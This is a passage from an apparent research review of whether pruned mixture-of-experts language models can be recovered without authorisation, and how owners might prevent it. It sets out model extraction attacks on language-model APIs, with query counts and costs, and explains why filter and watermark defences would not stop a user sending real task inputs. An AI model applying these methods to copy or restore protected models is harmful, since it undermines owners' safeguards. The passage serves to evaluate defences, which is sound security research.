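| No general instructions | 54.21 | 48.17 | 3.01 |

The pruned model scored 1.14 on GSM8K before training, and it recovered almost none of its mathematical ability when trained without mathematics prompts. A selection method that neglected one kind of prompt could therefore do much worse than a random sample of all three kinds.

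Within a single subject, the evidence on prompt selection is mixed and comes from unpruned models. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Count*, found that targeted selection did not consistently beat random sampling in on-policy distillation. Very few prompts were often enough. In one case, training on a single maths prompt gave a score of 44.74, compared with 46.77 for 3,840 prompts. The choice of a single prompt could still matter a great deal, as some programming prompts left the student worse than before training. The best source of prompts also changed with the teacher, even for the same student and test.

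*What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for selection. Training on eight hard maths problems gave an average score of 53.6%, compared with 53.7% for the full set of 17,000. When the model was trained on a single problem, each of the eight hard problems tested gave better results than any of the eight easy ones.

Hard problems lost nearly all their advantage when Hou and colleagues cut the answers to the same length, so they credit the longer reasoning that such problems produce. High entropy did not explain the advantage, which is a reason to doubt that uncertainty sampling would find the best prompts. Their measure of difficulty also needs an answer key, because it depends on how often the two models answer correctly. Choosing prompts that produce long answers would not require a key, but a pruned model's longest answers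 may just be loops of repeated text.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general criterion for choosing prompts, which is that the student must have something to learn from the prompt and the teacher must be able to give reliable guidance on it. For a pruned model, divergence from the original model measures the first condition without labels. PASER selects data partly by this divergence, but only from examples that already have answers. No published study seems to have compared active learning with random sampling for choosing which prompts the original model should answer.

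Even using far fewer prompts might save little money. Wang and colleagues generated 3,840 answers whether they used one prompt or 3,840, so using fewer prompts did not reduce the computation. Fewer prompts would save money only if the developer could also train for fewer steps, or if the prompts were hard to obtain, as medical records might be.

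## What supervision an unauthorised user would need

Needing fewer labels makes unauthorised reuse easier only if the need for human labels was an obstacle. Guha Neogi and colleagues assume that it was. They also allow for an attacker who can only see which experts the router picks. Such an attacker could rank the experts but would need the weights to delete any of them. Ranking also requires running the full model on the task inputs, so it is not obvious why the attacker would then pay annotators to answer them.

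The need for annotators depends on what the user still has when recovery training begins.

| What the user has | Source of labels | What active learning can save |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | The original model's answers | Computation |
| Only the pruned model, for a task with public labelled data | Existing datasets | Training time |
| Only the pruned model, plus a capable model that answers queries | That model's answers | Query fees |
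| Only the pruned model, with no labelled data and no capable model | People | Human labelling |

Guha Neogi and colleagues do not separate these situations. Their loop counts each label the same, whether it comes from a human annotator or an "external source".

### With the original weights

Someone who still has the original weights can use the original model to label the data, as in self-distillation. For classification this takes almost no extra compute, because the run that ranks the experts can also produce the labels.

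If the original model is often wrong on a task, human labels would mainly teach it the task. A licensed user would need them too, so pruning without permission does not add to the need for human labels in this case.

An unauthorised user does not have to prune the model. Pruning mainly saves memory, so if recovery became expensive, the user could rent a larger machine and run the whole model. The cost of renting it limits what the user would sensibly pay for labels.

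### With public labelled data

The Mixtral experiment simulates a shortage of labels on tasks where labels are plentiful. A user who has only a pruned model, perhaps because someone else published it or because the original is too large to run, can still download the GLUE labels for free. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) lists 67,349 training examples for SST-2 and 392,702 for MNLI, two of the three GLUE tests in the experiment. The random-sampling run used 10,000 labels, about 2% of that combined total, and the active-learning run used 6,000, or 1.3%. XSum also comes with a summary for every article, and the random-sampling run used 20,000 of them.

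When labels are free, using more of them usually works better than carefully choosing fewer. When Krishna and colleagues trained BERT-large on a tenth of the MNLI examples, it scored 81.9%, compared with 85.8% for the full set. On SST-2, the scores were 90.4% and 93.1%. Active learning might still shorten training, but scoring the pool of candidate examples would take computation.

A pruned Mixtral would also probably not be worth having for these tasks, because BERT-large is free and far smaller than even the two-expert version. BERT-large's two full-data scores average 89.5%, while the unpruned Mixtral scored 86.1% on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI. The comparison is loose, because the tests are not quite the same and Guha Neogi and colleagues did not fine-tune the unpruned model. Still, someone who only wants to sort film reviews has little reason to misuse a large model. The incentive is stronger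 for tasks that small free models do badly, so a test of unauthorised reuse should include some of those.

### With another model to query

A user who cannot run the original model may still be able to query it through a paid interface, or to query another capable model. Training a copy on a model's answers is called model extraction, and early research on it borrowed methods directly from active learning.

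Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, treat the attacker as the learner and the victim's model as an annotator paid a fixed fee per answer. Unlike the users discussed so far, this attacker can invent inputs instead of choosing them from a pool, which suits methods like the binary search described earlier. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, about 900 queries ($0.09) were enough to copy most linear classifiers. If the server randomly altered its answers at a constant rate, the attacker needed about 36,500 queries ($3.65).

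Choosing queries carefully mattered less for language models. Krishna and colleagues sent fine-tuned BERT-large models either sequences of random words or text based on Wikipedia, then trained new BERT-large models on the answers. The table shows the results for each task when the number of queries equalled the number of examples in the original training set.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim's accuracy | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
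|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |

Attempts to construct better queries with active-learning algorithms had limited success, but some queries were more useful than others. For a question-answering task, five versions of the victim model that differed only in their random seed were used to sort the queries by how well the models' answers agreed. Copies trained on the high-agreement queries did better than copies trained on the same number of random or low-agreement queries.

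Query by committee would choose the queries on which the models agreed least. With nonsensical inputs, though, disagreement may just mean that the question has no sensible answer. The five models were also possible teachers, whereas active learning normally measures the student's uncertainty. The result fits the earlier evidence that faulty examples in a pool can mislead uncertainty sampling, but it does not show that uncertainty sampling fails on ordinary inputs.

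Real task inputs made a bigger difference. A BERT-large model trained on 39,000 labelled MNLI examples scored 81.9%, while copies trained on nearly four million queries reached only 77.6% with random words and 79.3% with Wikipedia text. The first model had human labels and the copies had a model's answers, but later work suggests this is not the main reason for the difference. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) trained copies on real task inputs labelled with the victim's full probabilities, only its top answer, or the correct answers from the dataset. The copies did almost equally well with all three and learned at similar speeds.

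Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim model is mainly a source of labels, and that having inputs from the right task matters more than how an attacker chooses queries. On MNLI, the victim scored 83.64%, a copy trained on a random tenth of the victim's training inputs scored 77.85%, and a copy trained on half of them scored 81.94%.

The attacker in the Mixtral scenario already has suitable inputs and needs only cheap answers. Krishna and colleagues' MNLI estimate is about $0.99 per 1,000 queries. At that price, using active learning to reduce the number of labels from 10,000 to 6,000 would lower the cost from about $10 to about $6. These are 2019 prices for classifying short texts, and answers from a large model could cost much more, especially if it has to write summaries. Even at 100 times the price, active learning would save about $400.

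A provider can try to stop such queries, but the two defences that Krishna and colleagues tested would not make labels much more expensive for this user. One is a filter that detects nonsensical queries, so it would not catch someone sending ordinary task inputs. The other is a watermark, in which the provider gives wrong answers to 0.1% of queries and later checks whether a suspected copy repeats them. The provider can identify a copy this way only if the copy's owner lets others query it.

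### When people must supply the labels

Active learning directly reduces human labelling only when the user has neither labelled data nor a model that can do the task. An example is sorting documents into a company's own categories, using rules that no available model applies reliably.

The user needs human labels to restore a lost skill only if the original model could do the task but is now out of reach, and no other model is an adequate substitute. If no available model can do the task, the original may never have been able to do it either, and the labels would then teach a new skill instead of restoring a lost one.

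Labelling data for a simple classification task costs little. Shafran and colleagues cite 2024 prices for labelling images. Google Cloud charged $35 per 1,000 images for the first 50,000, and Amazon charged $0.04 per image. The table applies these prices to the label counts from the Mixtral experiment on GLUE, assuming that simple text labels cost about the same. The last two rows also include the roughly 5,200 validation labels needed to measure an accuracy of 84% to within one point.

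| Method | Labels | At $35 per 1,000 | At $0.04 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10,000 | $350 | $400 |
| Active learning | 6,000 | $210 | $240 |
| Random sampling, with validation | 15,200 | $532 | $608 |
| Active learning, with validation | 11,200 | $392 | $448 |

Active learning saves $140 to $160 whether or not the user pays for validation labels, but paying for them reduces the saving from 40% to 26% of the total cost. Even if three annotators labelled every example, active learning would save less than $500 on training labels. A few hundred dollars is unlikely to stop someone who can obtain and run a large model without permission.

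The saving would disappear if the ambiguous examples that active learning selects cost two-thirds more to label. Selecting them also takes computation. If the pool is as large as the SST-2 and MNLI training sets combined and each round adds 1,000 labels, six rounds take about 2.7 million scoring runs. At $0.00006 per run, that would cancel a saving of $160. For a model with 13 billion parameters and inputs of about 50 tokens, the scoring needs roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or a few hours on a data-centre GPU. That would probably use up only part of the saving, and scoring a random tenth of the pool would cost much less. But the user also has to retrain the model after each round, and a few hours of a programmer's time could easily cost more than $160.

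Labels that require an expert change this calculation. Shafran and colleagues expect medical labels to cost more than ordinary ones but give no price. Using 6,000 labels instead of 10,000 saves the price of 4,000 labels. At $2.50 per label, that saves $10,000, and the cost of the computation used to select examples hardly matters.

The cost of validation matters more when experts do the labelling. At $2.50 each, 5,200 validation labels cost $13,000, which is more than active learning saves. A user who accepts a margin of error of about three points needs only 500 labels, which cost $1,250. An unauthorised user may well accept that, or skip validation and simply try the model. These sums all assume that the 40% saving is real, which the Mixtral experiment does not establish.

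The user's alternatives also limit what recovery is worth. Shafran and colleagues compare an attacker's costs with those of the owner. Copying a model pays if

nₐ · (pₐ + cₐ) < n · (p + c)

where n is the number of examples, p the price of a label and c the cost of collecting an input, with the subscript a for the attacker. In their example, the owner pays $2,400 to label 60,000 images. An attack that needs 20 million artificial queries pays only if an answer costs less than $0.00012. An attack with 3,000 real images, whose collection cost they ignore, pays at up to $0.80 per answer.

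For a pruned model, the right-hand side should be the cost of the cheapest lawful alternative. If a user could fine-tune a free model to the same accuracy with $400 of labels, they would have no reason to spend more than that on restoring a stolen one. Active learning could also reduce the cost of the lawful alternative, in which case it would not give the stolen model an advantage.

### Making recovery more expensive

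Guha Neogi and colleagues propose a defence called entangled experts, in which the owner trains the experts to share the knowledge that each task needs. In preliminary experiments, deleting even a few of these experts lowered accuracy to below 60%, which is a severe loss because guessing on the three GLUE tests would average about 44%.

There is much less evidence on recovery. Guha Neogi and colleagues write in one place that fine-tuning "fails to recover performance" and in another that it "only partially closes this gap". They include a graph for GLUE and mention similar trends on the other datasets, but their tables contain no recovery scores or label counts for entangled models. A large drop straight after pruning does not show whether training can restore the model, because training can sometimes repair very severe damage, as it did for the translation model with only four experts per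 layer.

It is also unclear why the defence works. The researchers suggest several ways to entangle experts, including penalising differences between their internal representations and making several experts contribute to the same predictions, but they do not specify which they used for their results. These methods could have opposite effects, since deleting one expert should do little harm if the others have learned the same things, but could damage every answer if each expert supplies a different part of it. The reported drop fits the second explanation better, although the researchers describe the experts as partially redundant.

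Entanglement would also require the owner to change how the model is trained, might make the full model worse, and would prevent authorised users from pruning it to fit cheaper hardware. An unauthorised user with the full weights and enough memory could keep all the experts instead of pruning any.

Guha Neogi and colleagues also propose restricting how users may fine-tune a model, but they did not test this. The owner would allow training only through a monitored service, or only on small added modules while the main weights stay frozen. Such limits can work for customers who never receive the weights, but they would not stop the attacker in the Mixtral scenario, who has the weights and can train them on other hardware. The proposal also mentions watermarks and logs, which might help the owner detect unauthorised use but don't increase the number of labels needed for recovery.

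### Releasing only a compressed model

An owner can also keep the original model and release a version that is meant to be too damaged to replace it. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) introduced a way of doing this that lets customers adapt a model to private data. The owner sends the customer a few of the model's layers, called the adapter, and a compressed stand-in for the rest, called the emulator. The customer trains the adapter with the emulator attached and sends the adapter back, and the owner puts it into the full model.

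The owner's protection depends on how much better the full model performs than the customer's emulator when both use the same adapter. Xiao and colleagues write that users of the compressed version cannot reach acceptable performance, "even with fine-tuning". In the language models they tested, the adapter was the first two and last two layers, and they made the emulator by removing layers from the middle. The table shows average accuracy on eight question-answering tests, calculated from their published scores.

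| Model | Layers released | Released version, untrained | Released version, adapter trained | Full model with trained adapter | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 20 of 48 | 37.7 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 2.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 12 of 24 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 22 of 32 | 28.5 | 35.6 | 53.0 | 17.4 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 of 30 | 35.7 | 42.0 | 52.1 | 10.1 |

For the two smaller models, the gap is under three points, and the released version with a trained adapter scores higher than the full model did before any training (41.9 for GPT2-XL and 42.5 for OPT-1.3B). For two image models, the gap averages less than half a point over six classification tests. A customer might reasonably find the released version good enough.

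The larger gaps may exist mainly because nobody had repaired those emulators. Xiao and colleagues trained the emulators of the two smaller models to reproduce the internal activations of the missing part, but lacked the computing resources to do this for the larger models. On Wikipedia text, this training narrowed the gap in perplexity from 10.8 to 2.7 for GPT2-XL and from 3.8 to 2.4 for OPT-1.3B. A customer could not repeat it exactly, because it requires the original model's activations, but could still train all the released layers on raw text and task data. Xiao and colleagues tested only what happens when the customer trains the adapter, and they leave the question of whether someone could reconstruct the full model to future research.

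Later methods are designed to widen the gap. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier versions for limited protection and compresses the remaining attention layers further to weaken the emulator. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a score to choose what to compress. The score favours compression that raises the emulator's loss but keeps the adapter's training signal close to the original model's. Both papers define protection as the gap that remains after the customer trains the adapter. The *GradOT* score estimates the loss immediately after compression, which is a poor guide to what further training could restore.

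Human labels are not much of a barrier, because offsite-tuning is designed for customers who already have labelled data. If the owner lets them query the adapted model, they can collect its answers too. Protection therefore depends on how well the released layers can recover without the original's weights. Withholding those weights probably makes recovery harder, because it rules out on-policy distillation from the original, but that doesn't show that recovery is impossible. Only tests with full recovery training can show how much protection an owner gets.

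Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that fine-tuning can at least partly restore harmful abilities after pruning.

### What a fair test would report

A fair test of a defence would measure recovery separately for each kind of access, because an average would hide the easiest route. As an invented example, suppose pruning reduces an entangled model's accuracy to 58%. Training on 6,000 human labels raises it to 70%, but training on the original model's outputs for 400,000 inputs raises it to 82%. A study that reported only the 70% would make the defence look much stronger than it is against someone who has the original weights.

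For each kind of access, the researchers would publish the full learning curve from repeated runs. They would also report separately the number of human labels used for training and validation, the number of queries to other models, and the computation used for selection and training. Readers could then work out the cost at their own prices, which matters because a label for an expert task may cost many times as much as one for a film review.

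The test also needs to measure the protected model's accuracy before pruning. If entanglement lowered it from 86% to 75%, part of the apparent protection would only reflect a less accurate starting model. Applying the same pruning and recovery to an unprotected version of the model would show how much of the remaining difficulty of recovery the defence causes.

Another useful baseline is what the user could achieve without the protected model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) includes a similar comparison, between a copied model's accuracy and a black-box baseline. For pruned models, the equivalent would include a free model of similar size, fine-tuned on the same labels. The choice of starting model can matter a lot. Krishna and colleagues used Wikipedia text to copy a BERT-large question-answering model. The copy scored 89.2 when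 it started from XLNet-large, a stronger public model, and 86.1 when it started from BERT-large. If a free model does as well as the restored one, the defence has removed the reason to steal the protected model for that task, even if recovery needs little labelled data.

A model that resists one recovery method may not resist others. The study of on-device protection limits its claim to the attack configuration it evaluated. A similar limit would apply to entangled experts, since a model that fails to recover with 6,000 actively chosen labels might still recover with more data, by training different weights, or by using answers from the original model.
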